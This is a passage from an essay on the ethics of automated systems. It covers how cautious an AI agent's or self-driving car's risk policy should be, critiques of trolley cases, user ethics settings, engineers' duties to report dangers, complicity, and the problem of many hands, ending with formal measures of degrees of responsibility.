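A menu of this kind partly answers Thoma's worry about fairness to users. Clatterbuck and colleagues want developers to publish track records, such as the percentage of flights missed by clients of a cautious or a bold travel assistant. A user who chooses a policy after seeing those figures can hardly complain that she wasn't consulted. People who share the road with a self-driving car, however, are not offered that choice.

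When designers do not know what users want, Thoma finds it attractive for them to adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, a principle she takes from the philosopher Lara Buchak. In Buchak's example, a carpool driver needs her passengers' permission to drive with broken seatbelts, but not to arrive late because she was fixing them. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that caution can also harm people by depriving them of a chance at something better. Thoma's second case makes this objection more serious, because caution would lead to about 100 more deaths.

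They also observe that repetition can change what a single user wants. Many people would refuse a coin flip that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails, but would accept 100 of them. The average gain is $125 per flip (they put it at $250), and the chance of losing money over 100 flips is only about 7 percent. A person whose AI agent makes thousands of small decisions for her may therefore have good reason to judge them in aggregate. The conflict Thoma describes arises only for choices that are rare and serious for each person but common for the designer.

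### Trolley cases and their critics

Much of the writing on self-driving cars considers one crash at a time, as a trolley case. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, specifies that the car has only two options, each with a known outcome. For example, it can carry on and kill five pedestrians, or swerve and kill its passenger.

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, doubts that a car can face an unavoidable collision and still have enough control to determine who gets hurt. At low speed it may have that control, but a passenger would probably survive hitting a wall. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger, the car may be unable to steer in time. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, goes further, arguing that, given tyre grip and the information available to the car, braking in a straight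 line is always less risky than swerving.

Himmelreich would rather discuss ordinary driving, such as how much to slow down at a crosswalk with a poor view. One person's habits at crosswalks make little difference, but a self-driving car's behaviour becomes a general policy, and a small change to it trades deaths and injuries against traffic speed across a whole city. He also thinks that people who disagree deeply about values need a political compromise on such a policy, whereas in a trolley case one person gives a moral verdict.

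Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects to trolley cases on technical grounds. She expects self-driving cars to make a sequence of decisions from incomplete information, updating their estimates as they go. To teach a car what to do in a trolley case, engineers would have to specify the right answer in advance and train the car on hundreds or thousands of variants. Roff thinks we should question engineers about the objectives they chose and how they trade off conflicting ones.

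Basl and Behrends (2020), in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, illustrate the gap between a case and a policy with two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to devote half of the car's training data to unavoidable accidents. The other wants to leave such accidents out, because training for them could make the car worse at ordinary driving and even cause more accidents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the extra training would save four lives in each of ten rare accidents a year but cause 100 more deaths in ordinary traffic. Leaving it out would then save a net 60 lives a year. In those ten accidents the car might hit five people when it could have hit one, and a video of any of them would make the programmers look monstrous, even though they had correctly followed their principle of saving as many lives as possible.

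Keeling accepts that trolley cases cannot supply instructions for a car, but defends them as a way of finding out what matters morally. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which helps to predict how real gases behave although no gas is ideal. In one of his cases, a motorcyclist is skidding toward a crowd. The car can save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist, which would kill him, or it can brake, in which case the crowd will die. Keeling thinks it is permissible to brake. If so, minimizing harm cannot be all that matters. He agrees with Himmelreich that the rules for cars need broad acceptance, but denies that acceptance is enough, since a society could agree on immoral rules.

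Keeling's defence is compatible with most of what Basl and Behrends say, because they also think that trolley cases can test principles. Its weak point is its treatment of risk. Keeling thinks trolley cases help to settle what is valuable, and he treats how to weigh valuable outcomes under uncertainty as an additional problem. Thoma cites him as an example of a moral philosopher who leaves risk to decision theorists. Her two cases show why that is a mistake, since everyone in them agrees that what matters is the number of lives, but they can still disagree about the design.

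However, adding up cases does not overturn every verdict about a single case. Repetition undermines the coordinator's preference for a sure rescue because the bad luck she feared becomes very unlikely. It does not undermine the objection of someone who thinks it wrong to kill the motorcyclist, since she would see a thousand such accidents as a thousand wrongful killings.

### Personal, mandatory or no settings

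One way to respect disagreement is to let each user choose an ethics setting, which determines how the car weighs her safety against other people's. Defenders of personal settings say that a mandatory setting would be paternalistic. Thoma replies that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was hers to make, and it is hard to see why a car owner should decide how much risk pedestrians run.

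Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that a mandatory setting would be in everyone's interest, because personal settings would probably lead to a prisoner's dilemma. For example, in a hypothetical city of a million people, 100 unavoidable crashes a year each threaten either a car's one passenger or three other people on the road, and everyone is equally likely to be in any of these positions. A selfish car protects its passenger, and an altruistic car protects the three others. The table gives one person's yearly risk of death.

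| Her setting | Everyone else altruistic | Everyone else selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 1 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| Selfish | Almost zero | 3 in 10,000 |

Each person is safer with the selfish setting, whatever the others do. But if everyone chooses it, each person's risk is 3 in 10,000, three times what it would be if everyone chose the altruistic setting. Making the altruistic setting mandatory therefore makes everyone safer. Thoma's lane change differs because one car's choice does not affect the odds that any other car faces. A user who dislikes the risk of killing two people will still dislike it if everyone else's car takes that risk.

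Gogoll and Müller's argument depends on people choosing selfishly, and the evidence on this is mixed. Himmelreich cites research by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues in which most people were unwilling to use a car that made the decisions they considered ethical. But in a representative survey in Germany, Krügel found participants willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users. The survey concerned risks in regular traffic, which are easier to accept than certain death, and participants did not have to take the risks they accepted. Even if most people are generous, a mandatory setting would stop the rest from making themselves safer at the others' expense.

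*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues against both personal and mandatory settings and defends having none. Having no settings avoids asking anyone to rank lives, but it is still a choice the designers make. Basl and Behrends point out that a car whose makers never trained it for unavoidable accidents will still respond in some way when it is in one.

### Cars that meet other cars

Even a good setting for each car may not be enough once the cars share a road. In *Self-Driving Cars and Engineering Ethics*, Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017) imagine two cars from rival makers side by side in heavy traffic, one trying to leave the highway and the other trying to join it. Each might pass every test on its own, as both teams' software did at the carmaker, and the two could still block each other. A rule giving one of them priority would solve this, but someone has to write the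 rule, get competing companies to adopt it and decide whether human drivers must obey it too. Borenstein and colleagues consider common standards, communication between cars and central control of intersections, and find significant shortcomings in all of them.

In LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), Thoma notes that designers who take the aggregate view can look for the set of driving styles that is safest for everyone overall, while those who consider one user at a time have to treat the behaviour of all other cars as fixed.

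Some injustices are visible only when many cases are compared. Himmelreich points out that damages in the United States depend partly on the income that a victim's dependents lose. Manufacturers therefore have a financial incentive to make their cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. A car might seem to slow down enough at any one crosswalk, and only someone who compared crosswalks across the city would notice that poorer pedestrians faced a greater risk.

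## What an individual engineer answers for

If a company's cars slow down less for poorer pedestrians, its engineers are likely to notice first, because they have the data from every crosswalk. In *Ethical Responsibilities of Engineers in Large Organizations* (1981), the philosopher Richard De George used the case of the Ford Pinto to ask what engineers who know about a danger should do. The Pinto, a small car of the 1970s, had its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a collision from behind could rupture the tank and start a fire. Ford's crash tests had revealed the danger, and De George asked whether the engineers who knew about it should have told the public.

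He held that an engineer *may* go public when three conditions are met, and *must* when two more are also met. The last column of the table applies these conditions to a test engineer at the carmaker who discovers that the software misses people carrying bulky loads.

| De George's condition | Needed before she | At the carmaker |
|---|---|---|
| The product will do serious and considerable harm to the public | may report | Cars will hit people at full speed |
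| She has told her immediate superior | may report | She has shown the failed runs to the head of sensing |
| She has exhausted the channels inside the company, up to the board | may report | The safety office, the chief executive and the board have all turned her away |
| She has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer | must report | An outside expert could repeat the failures from her logs |
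| She has strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm | must report | The regulator has ordered recalls over similar faults |

De George concluded that the Ford engineers had no duty to go public. He thought engineers must do their work well and tell management what they discover about safety, but need not insist that management accept their standards. He did not think that how much to spend on extra safety was an engineering question. As Borenstein and colleagues describe his view, the safety standards of the time are a minimum for any design, customers are entitled to know how safe a car is, and regulators are primarily responsible for correcting dangerous designs.

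This spares engineers from risking their careers every time they disagree with a manager, and spares the public many false alarms. But the last condition excuses engineers too often, because they seldom have strong evidence of what a warning will achieve. They have the least evidence when their company and the regulator have both ignored earlier warnings, so the condition removes their duty to speak when the public most needs them to. A more reasonable condition would require a fair chance of preventing the harm, and accept a smaller chance when the harm is greater.

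Borenstein and colleagues object mainly to the role De George gives regulators. The Pinto met the rear-collision standards of its day, so leaving the problem to regulators meant waiting until people had died. They expect relying on regulators to work even less well for self-driving cars. The Pinto was dangerous because of where one part was placed, whereas a self-driving car runs on about 100 million lines of code, by an estimate they cite, and can fail because of how its parts interact. A regulator is unlikely to find such a failure unless the engineers look for it. Borenstein and colleagues want every company to show on test tracks, before releasing a car, that it will not make the roads less safe. They hold design engineers responsible for these trials along with managers and regulators, and the engineers remain responsible even when management pushes back.

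According to *Ethics and the organizational person* (1991), which reviews the dispute over De George, engineers have the same ethical responsibilities as any other employee in a relevantly similar position. This is plausible for reporting, since an accountant who came across the failed test runs and understood them would have as much reason to report them as the test engineer. But it is the test engineer's job to look for failures, and nobody expects that of an accountant.

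### Decisions and foreseeable effects

Borenstein and colleagues address designers more than coders. A designer has a say in higher-level decisions, such as whether the car will rely on input from its user. A coder mostly implements what a designer specifies and is responsible for lower-level decisions. They admit that the line is not always sharp, and lower-level decisions can matter a great deal. For example, the carmaker's specification might not set how long the software should keep track of an object that passes out of view, and a coder might pick half a second because it makes the tests run faster. If the car then loses track of a child who has stepped behind a parked van, the coder made the decision that mattered, which is why the distinction is more useful for classifying decisions than for classifying engineers.

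Griffin, Green and Welie (2023) interviewed 40 developers for *The ethical agency of AI developers*. They found that the developers had some authority to intervene in their systems for ethical reasons, but often did not realize how many ethical decisions they made.

Borenstein and colleagues recommend "The Rules", which Miller developed with other computer scientists, engineers and ethicists. Rule 1 assigns moral responsibility for a computing artifact, and for its foreseeable effects, to everyone who helps to design it, build it or put it into use. They share this responsibility with one another and with anyone who knowingly uses the artifact. Under Rule 2, a person's responsibility does not shrink because more people join the project, and it covers the effects *that person* could reasonably foresee. Two engineers working on the same car can therefore be responsible for different effects.

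Some foreseeable effects are ones nobody intends. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, which still needed the driver's attention, hit a tractor-trailer turning left in front of it. Borenstein and colleagues call this the first reported fatal accident involving a self-driving car. They cite a journalist who argued that the problem was drivers who trusted the system too much and stopped watching the road. Tesla's designers presumably did not want that, but they could foresee that drivers would be tempted to look away when the car steered itself for long stretches.

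Limiting responsibility to foreseeable effects is fair to engineers, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them ignorant. An engineer who does not know who the customer is can foresee less, so under Rule 2 she answers for less. Rule 4 partly corrects this by requiring her to make a reasonable effort to consider the people and institutions around the artifact, so she cannot escape responsibility by never asking where her code will go. If she asks and her manager lies to her, she has a good excuse and the manager bears much of the responsibility.

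### "Someone else would have built it"

An engineer who foresees the harm might reply that someone else would have built the system anyway. Davis answers, correctly, that what others would have done does not change what the engineer did, but this does not explain why the act was wrong if it left nobody worse off. Philosophers have proposed several explanations, and a case from *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) helps to compare them.

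An AI engineer told Widder and Nafus that her team usually helped companies automate quality control. One potential client instead wanted the team to track garment workers, and its training videos showed people working from six in the morning to nine at night. The client called the job "object tracking". The engineer realized that the system would report people as doing nothing whenever they took a break. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client pulled out. Suppose instead that ten engineers had built the system, each making it slightly more accurate, and that the company could have replaced any of them within a week.

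In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who arrive in a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. If each bandit takes one villager's plate, each has robbed someone. But suppose there are a hundred beans on every plate, and each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet everyone goes hungry. Glover thinks it would be absurd to say that the bandits have done nothing wrong. If it takes a hundred such thefts to make a noticeable difference, each theft does a hundredth of the harm. In the same way, if the ten engineers' improvements together take ten minutes of rest a day from each garment worker, each engineer is responsible for one of those minutes. With 2,000 workers, each engineer is responsible for more than 33 hours of lost rest a day.

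Glover's principle works when harm comes in degrees and the contributions add up. Harm from software often does not add up this way. If the tracking system is useless until all ten components work, one component does no harm by itself, and Glover did not apply his principle to cases with a sharp threshold, such as an election. The principle also does not resolve an engineer's objection that her replacement would have taken the same minute from the workers. Glover took that objection seriously because he was suspicious of people who keep themselves blameless when it does nothing for the victims. He looked for an answer in side effects, such as the way one refusal can encourage others.

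In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed contributions that make no difference to the outcome. In one example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act harms nobody by itself. The people who together do the harm are the smallest group such that the harm would not have happened if they had all acted differently.

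Parfit's principle gives the right answer about two managers who both approve a dangerous release when one approval would have been enough. It works less well when job applicants are waiting to replace an engineer who refuses. The garment engineer's replacement never wrote any code, so there is no act of his to include in the set. If the company could have replaced all ten engineers, the workers would still have been tracked even if all ten had refused. Parfit could add the applicants to the group, since they would have had to refuse too, but then they would share in harming workers they had never heard of.

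Another of Parfit's arguments is probably more useful to a large AI team. He warns against ignoring very small chances, using the design of nuclear reactors as his example. Suppose every important component has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing and causing a catastrophe. With 100 reactors and 1,000 such components in each, the designers should expect a catastrophe about every ten days. An engineer makes the same mistake by dismissing a fault because it affects only one chatbot conversation in a million. If the chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, the fault will occur about 100 times a day.

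Christopher Kutz's central example in *Complicity* (2000) is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, when more than a thousand aircraft took part in raids that would have burned the city even if any one of them had been missing. Kutz holds each crew member accountable for what they all did together, whether or not that person made a difference, because each intentionally took part. He requires an intention to do one's part, however small, in a joint project. The ten engineers would have had that intention, since they would have known they were building a tool to watch people at work. The willing replacements are irrelevant on this view because they took no part.

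Kutz has the most convincing reply to the excuse when a project's purpose is itself objectionable. His account is less useful for harms further from that purpose. One of Widder and Nafus's participants compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer turns a pipe into a gun barrel. The equipment maker has not joined a project to make guns, so he is not complicit in Kutz's sense, though he might still be responsible under Rule 1 if he could foresee the use. The account also fits accidents poorly. The carmaker's staff took part in building a braking system, not in running a man over, and the better question is whether they were careless. Almost everyone in a large team takes part in the project somehow, and taking part does not settle how much each person answers for.

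Engineers who use the excuse should also check whether it is true. The garment project ended because one team stalled, and the engineer said that "thankfully it didn't go anywhere". The company evidently did not hurry to find more willing engineers.

### How much control engineers have

On Kutz's view, an engineer can be accountable for an outcome she could not have changed, although blame usually requires control. An engineer may be free to refuse a task even if refusing would not change the product. Interviews with engineers provide evidence about both their freedom to refuse and the effect of refusing, but the researchers do not always separate the two.

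Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, analyzed interviews with AI and software engineers at startups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build their categories from the interviews instead of testing a hypothesis. In every participant they found what they call "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The engineers recognized harms and cared about them, but their concerns did not shape the outcome. Vlasceanu and colleagues attribute this to five features of the work:

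- Engineers work at a distance from the people who use the system.
- Companies hand ethics over to tools and checklists.
- Leaders reward speed more than rigor.
- Commercial pressure wears down people's ethical motivation over time.
- Engineers have to make ethical judgements for which they have no training.

*AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), the University of Manchester's announcement of the study, quotes Vlasceanu as saying that raising concerns "costs you professionally". It does not give the number of interviewees, and the team plans a larger survey to test the findings.

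These results are better evidence that speaking up is risky than that engineers are powerless. One participant thought all of the concerns were valid and that "none of them get raised". If nobody raises a concern, nobody finds out whether management would have acted on it. Davis would reply that these engineers still had a choice. He is right that they controlled whether they spoke up, but what they risked by speaking up still affects how much blame they deserve. An engineer who would lose her visa along with her job deserves more understanding for her silence than a wealthy colleague who could find another job in a week.

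More direct evidence shows that raising a concern often fails. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21, across five continents. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even relatively powerful engineers often lacked the power to resolve them, and personal insecurity and their organizations' incentives got in the way. A senior engineer who objects and loses the argument has used what control she had, so it would be unfair to blame her for the decision, although people can still ask why she carried it out.

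Widder and Nafus studied how the division of labor affects engineers' sense of responsibility. They interviewed 27 people with AI expertise in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, including employees of eight companies, university researchers and open-source contributors. All but one identified as men. Many of them built modules, self-contained pieces of software that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. Working this way saves a programmer from understanding the whole system, but it also makes it easy to think of any harm as someone else's responsibility.

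The participants did this at every stage. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation did not think it was his job to deal with bias in the output, because he thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible. Closer to the users, a technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality products for defense clients was glad to have program managers as a buffer between his engineers and the customers. One man learned from an announcement that executives had canceled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but wished he had been involved.

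Some of these people did lack knowledge. A student building software to detect cancer did not know what the X-ray machine looked like, so he could hardly have judged the limits of its images. Others had more control than they acknowledged. The translation engineer relied on a framework he had not built, and played down his ability to vet it or choose another. Widder and Nafus noticed that participants often used the passive voice to describe decisions they could have made differently, as if no one had selected the data. They also point out that their findings concern work outside the largest companies that build and deploy their own systems, so the findings may not apply to the leading AI developers.

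*From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* describes a "dual-use agency gap" among academic researchers, who are often even further from the product. Military and surveillance systems can draw on civilian research, but the researchers frequently have no institutional means of influencing how others deploy their work. Researchers without that influence can still answer for what they choose to study and publish.

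Workplaces also influence what engineers recognize as an ethical problem. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people who design or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking, in law enforcement, business, research and survivor support. Many were sincerely committed to acting ethically, but their profession, role and institution affected which issues they thought required action. Some concerns made it into the system, while people narrowed or postponed others. This affects the knowledge condition for moral responsibility as much as the control condition. Someone who has learned at work to regard a danger as outside her field may honestly not think about it, and whether that excuses her depends on whether she should have thought about it.

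Some engineers may also be willing to build features that restrict people's freedoms. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 developers by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74 percent said they would implement a feature that restricted certain human freedoms. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025), which appears to draw on the same survey, reports that developers often face ethical dilemmas and pressure from above. The question about freedoms was hypothetical and rather vague, since a security feature that watches citizens could be anything from a camera in a station to a tool for finding dissidents. Still, it is hard to attribute all of the 74 percent to helplessness.

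*Excuses, excuses* (2025), also by Griffin, Green and Welie, uses earlier studies of developers to examine the excuses they can draw from the problem of many hands. The three conclude that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their assigned role, but have no strong community they can ask to scrutinize their choices. Griffin argues against the excuse more simply in Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, observing that individual developers always carry out the work.

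The studies suggest that engineers usually control their own contribution but seldom the product. An engineer can therefore be to blame for writing a misleading test report, or for keeping quiet about a fault, without being to blame for the company's decision to sell. She also has options besides obeying or resigning. Rob Howard, a developer interviewed by IT Brew, says many organizations will move someone off a project if she asks, though that doesn't help an engineer who objects to the whole business. The garment team stalled, which protected those workers from that system. But because the team objected only through inaction, nothing prevented the company from accepting a similar job the next year.

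### Quitting and staying

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities from a huge amount of data. He accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, his previous employer, of risking everyone's lives by racing toward self-improving superintelligence (Huamani, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, Associated Press, 2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He also called on other staff to rethink their work (*Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

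Coxon had spent three years at the two companies, but only four months at Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. This is compatible with his charge that neither company acts responsibly if taking part in the race is itself irresponsible. His complaint would then be more about what the companies have chosen to build, and how fast, than about anyone's conduct at work.

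De George's conditions do not fit Coxon well, because they are about an engineer who reveals a danger that her company has documented and kept from the public. Frances Haugen was closer to that in 2021, when she left Facebook with internal research on Instagram's harm to teenage girls and testified before the US Senate. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), an essay by a software engineer, treats Haugen and Coxon as having done the same thing. But Haugen's documents let outsiders check what she said about a harm that was already happening. Coxon gave his own judgement about a future harm, which AI companies had sometimes warned of themselves. An engineer needs no special justification for resigning and giving an opinion, so what Coxon did was clearly permissible. It is much less clear whether his colleagues *must* follow him.

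Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), agreed with Coxon and stayed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. In the reply, which Antonin quotes, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building.

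People who stay can argue that the company will build the models with or without them, and that the models will be safer if careful people do the work. Parfit's point about small chances suggests that even a tiny influence matters when the stakes are this high. In a world of eight billion people, a researcher who reduced the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. But a researcher who raised the chance by the same amount, by making a dangerous model arrive sooner, would cause as many deaths. Nobody can measure effects this small, so the kind of work matters more than the calculation. Hubinger, whose job is to reduce the danger, has a better argument for staying than a pretraining researcher like Coxon, whose job was to make the models more capable. But even alignment work may help a company sell its models and speed up the race, so Hubinger's argument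 is not decisive either.

Antonin tells engineers who say they can change things from the inside to show what they have changed. That is fair, although an engineer who prevented or delayed a release may have little to show for it. He also says that Coxon tried to change things from the inside and nothing changed, but four months at Anthropic was a short trial. *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) raises a different worry about inside influence. It finds that AI developers' values diverge significantly from those of the broader public, so developers who stay to steer the technology may steer it in a direction most people would not choose.

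The claim that someone worse would take the job is weaker than it looks. Brookings' *Researchers united* notes that people who resign from AI companies are replaced by others, often with similar ideas. If so, another careful engineer will often replace one who leaves, and the employer will lose little except time. This also limits what quitting can achieve, at least for someone who leaves alone. Coxon probably had far more effect through publicity than by withdrawing his labor. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, but Sanders was already calling for regulation. Few engineers who resign can expect an audience of 100 million, so the attention Coxon received cannot justify a general duty to quit.

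An engineer who believes her work is gambling with other people's lives has a stronger reason to stop, one that does not depend on publicity or on who replaces her. On Kutz's account, she takes part in the gamble for as long as she helps build the system. Leaving ends her part in what the company does next, but she remains answerable for what she has already done. If a model Coxon helped train causes harm he could have foreseen at the time, he will still have to answer for his share in it.

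## When many people contribute to one harm

Hundreds of people may help train a model that later harms someone, and each can truthfully say that their part was small. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organization as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge officials individually, by whether their conduct helped cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

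Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that this approach applies more widely than people expect. An oil executive may have contributed less to a spill than the crew on the rig, but if he neglected a duty, people can fairly cite him as one of its most important causes. He also can't plead ignorance just because he didn't foresee which worker would skip which procedure. If he rewarded people for finishing quickly, he should have known that somebody was likely to skip a procedure.

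Thompson also answers the excuse that someone else would have done the same. If this excuse worked, responsibility would pass to the replacement, but the replacement could use it too, and so could the next person, until nobody was responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause of a harm if it would have been necessary for the harm in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce it.

He concedes that after investigators have blamed everyone for their own mistakes, the harm may still seem far greater than those mistakes combined. This is less puzzling than it seems, because the same thing happens when people act alone. For example, a driver who glances at her phone makes a modest mistake that can kill a family.

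Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem more narrowly in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015). They say it arises when a group has a morally objectionable gap in responsibility, and that a group can have a gap in one kind of responsibility but not in another. At the carmaker, everyone could explain their own part in the accident, so there was no gap in accountability, but nobody had a duty to check that the two teams' programs worked together. Gaps in forward-looking duties like this one are the most useful to look for, because a company can close them before anyone gets hurt.

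### Four barriers in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a computerized society, which she revisited for machine learning with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues in 2022. One of the four is "many hands", the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for a harm to which many people contributed. If a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, one group may have chosen the training data, another written the safety rules, another run the tests and another built the app, perhaps at a different company.

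Another barrier is the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable. Developers of language models can talk this way about "hallucinations", which are plausible but false statements. Nobody can promise to eliminate hallucinations, but a company that sells a legal research tool can still check that the cases the tool cites exist, and it should answer for not checking.

Nissenbaum also warned that people use the computer as a scapegoat. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer took the airline to a Canadian tribunal after its chatbot misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travelers. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

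The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. A company can guard a model as valuable property while using its terms of service to warn customers that the output may be wrong and to limit what it will pay for errors.

### What supply chains add

The carmaker could at least have listed everyone who worked on its braking feature. A hospital may not be able to do the same for a triage assistant from an outside vendor if the vendor uses another company's language model, and that model runs on rented servers and learned from data labeled by contractors abroad. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, 2023) describes such arrangements and uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see who else is involved. The company may know its own suppliers and customers but not theirs.

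Supply chains therefore make knowledge harder to obtain and remove common authority. A director at the carmaker could have ordered the two teams to run a joint test, but nobody can order the model developer, the vendor and the hospital to do so. The developer might change the model without knowing that a hospital depends on it, and the hospital might notice only when the assistant starts sending the wrong patients home. Contracts requiring notice of changes would help, but each company can only make them with companies it knows about.

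### Who could have prevented it

Computer scientists have recently tried to define the problem precisely. In a series of papers, Pavel Naumov of the University of Southampton and his co-authors call someone counterfactually responsible for an outcome if it happened and the person at some point had a way to prevent it, no matter what anyone else did. A responsibility void is an outcome for which nobody is responsible in this sense. Several of the papers call it a responsibility gap, a term that philosophers also use for a different problem, about learning systems. Diffusion of responsibility means that more than one person is responsible for the same outcome.

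*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) explains these ideas with an example adapted from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Two factories have stored a pollutant beside a river, and 15 kilograms of it will kill the fish. Suppose factory A has 20 kilograms, factory B has 10, and both dump everything. Only A is responsible, because only A could have saved the fish by holding back. B's 10 kilograms would not have killed them, but A's 20 were enough on their own.

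If each factory has 10 kilograms, the fish die only when both dump. Either factory could have saved them, so both are responsible. If each has 20 kilograms and they decide at the same moment, nobody is responsible when the fish die, because neither factory can guarantee that the fish will live when the other might dump.

| Stocks of A and B | How they decide | Only A dumps | Only B dumps | Both dump |
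|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg and 10 kg | Together | A | Fish live | A |
| 10 kg and 10 kg | Together | Fish live | Fish live | A and B |
| 20 kg and 20 kg | Together | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| 20 kg and 20 kg | A first, and B sees | Nobody | B | Nobody |

The last row shows how taking turns can shrink a void. If B knows that A has held back, B can save the fish and is responsible if it doesn't. Jiang and Naumov compare this to yield signs, which put drivers in an order so that a particular driver is responsible for a crash.

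Even when people decide in turn, there is not always someone responsible for the outcome. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes American states in which a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. If the board refuses, the governor can't overrule it. But the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency either, because the governor might have refused. An innocent prisoner can therefore die without anyone being counterfactually responsible. A product recall that needs the consent of both the safety team and the sales team has the same structure.

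Some of these verdicts are hard to accept. When both factories have 20 kilograms and only A dumps, A alone kills the fish, which would have lived if it had held back. A escapes responsibility only because B might have dumped. Similarly, a clemency board that refuses has guaranteed the prisoner's death. Naumov and his colleagues use a separate concept, "seeing to it", for someone whose action makes the harm unavoidable. Under this concept, the board and factory A are both responsible, as they should be.

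Few engineers can guarantee an outcome, and one who objects to a release usually just makes it less likely. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the approach to actions that change the probability of an outcome, and considers how agents would choose if they weighed their expected rewards against the responsibility they might incur.

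### Degrees of responsibility

An alternative is to let responsibility come in degrees. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the person's act decisive. If the act was not a cause, the degree is 0.

Suppose a committee of eleven approves a release by six votes to five. Each of the six votes was decisive, so k is 0 and each of those six members has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote was 11–0, five other members would have had to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so k is 5 and each member has a degree of 1/6. For the two factories with 20 kilograms each, A has a degree of 1 if it dumps alone and 1/2 if both dump, which is more sensible than "nobody" in both cases.

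Chockler and Halpern's measure also fits how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people played a counting game in groups and then assigned responsibility for the result. The measure predicted their answers better than a simple test of whether each player's action made a difference.

These degrees add up to 6 after the 6–5 vote and to 11/6 after the 11–0 vote, so anyone using them to divide a compensation bill would have to adjust them first. A company could also lower everyone's degree by inviting more people to vote. With 1,001 votes in favor and none against, each voter's degree is 1/501. But under "The Rules", the principles that Borenstein and his colleagues recommend, a person's responsibility does not shrink because more people join a project. The two views are compatible if the degree measures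 how much a vote mattered to the outcome and "The Rules" concern what the voter must answer for.

### Procedures that always leave someone responsible

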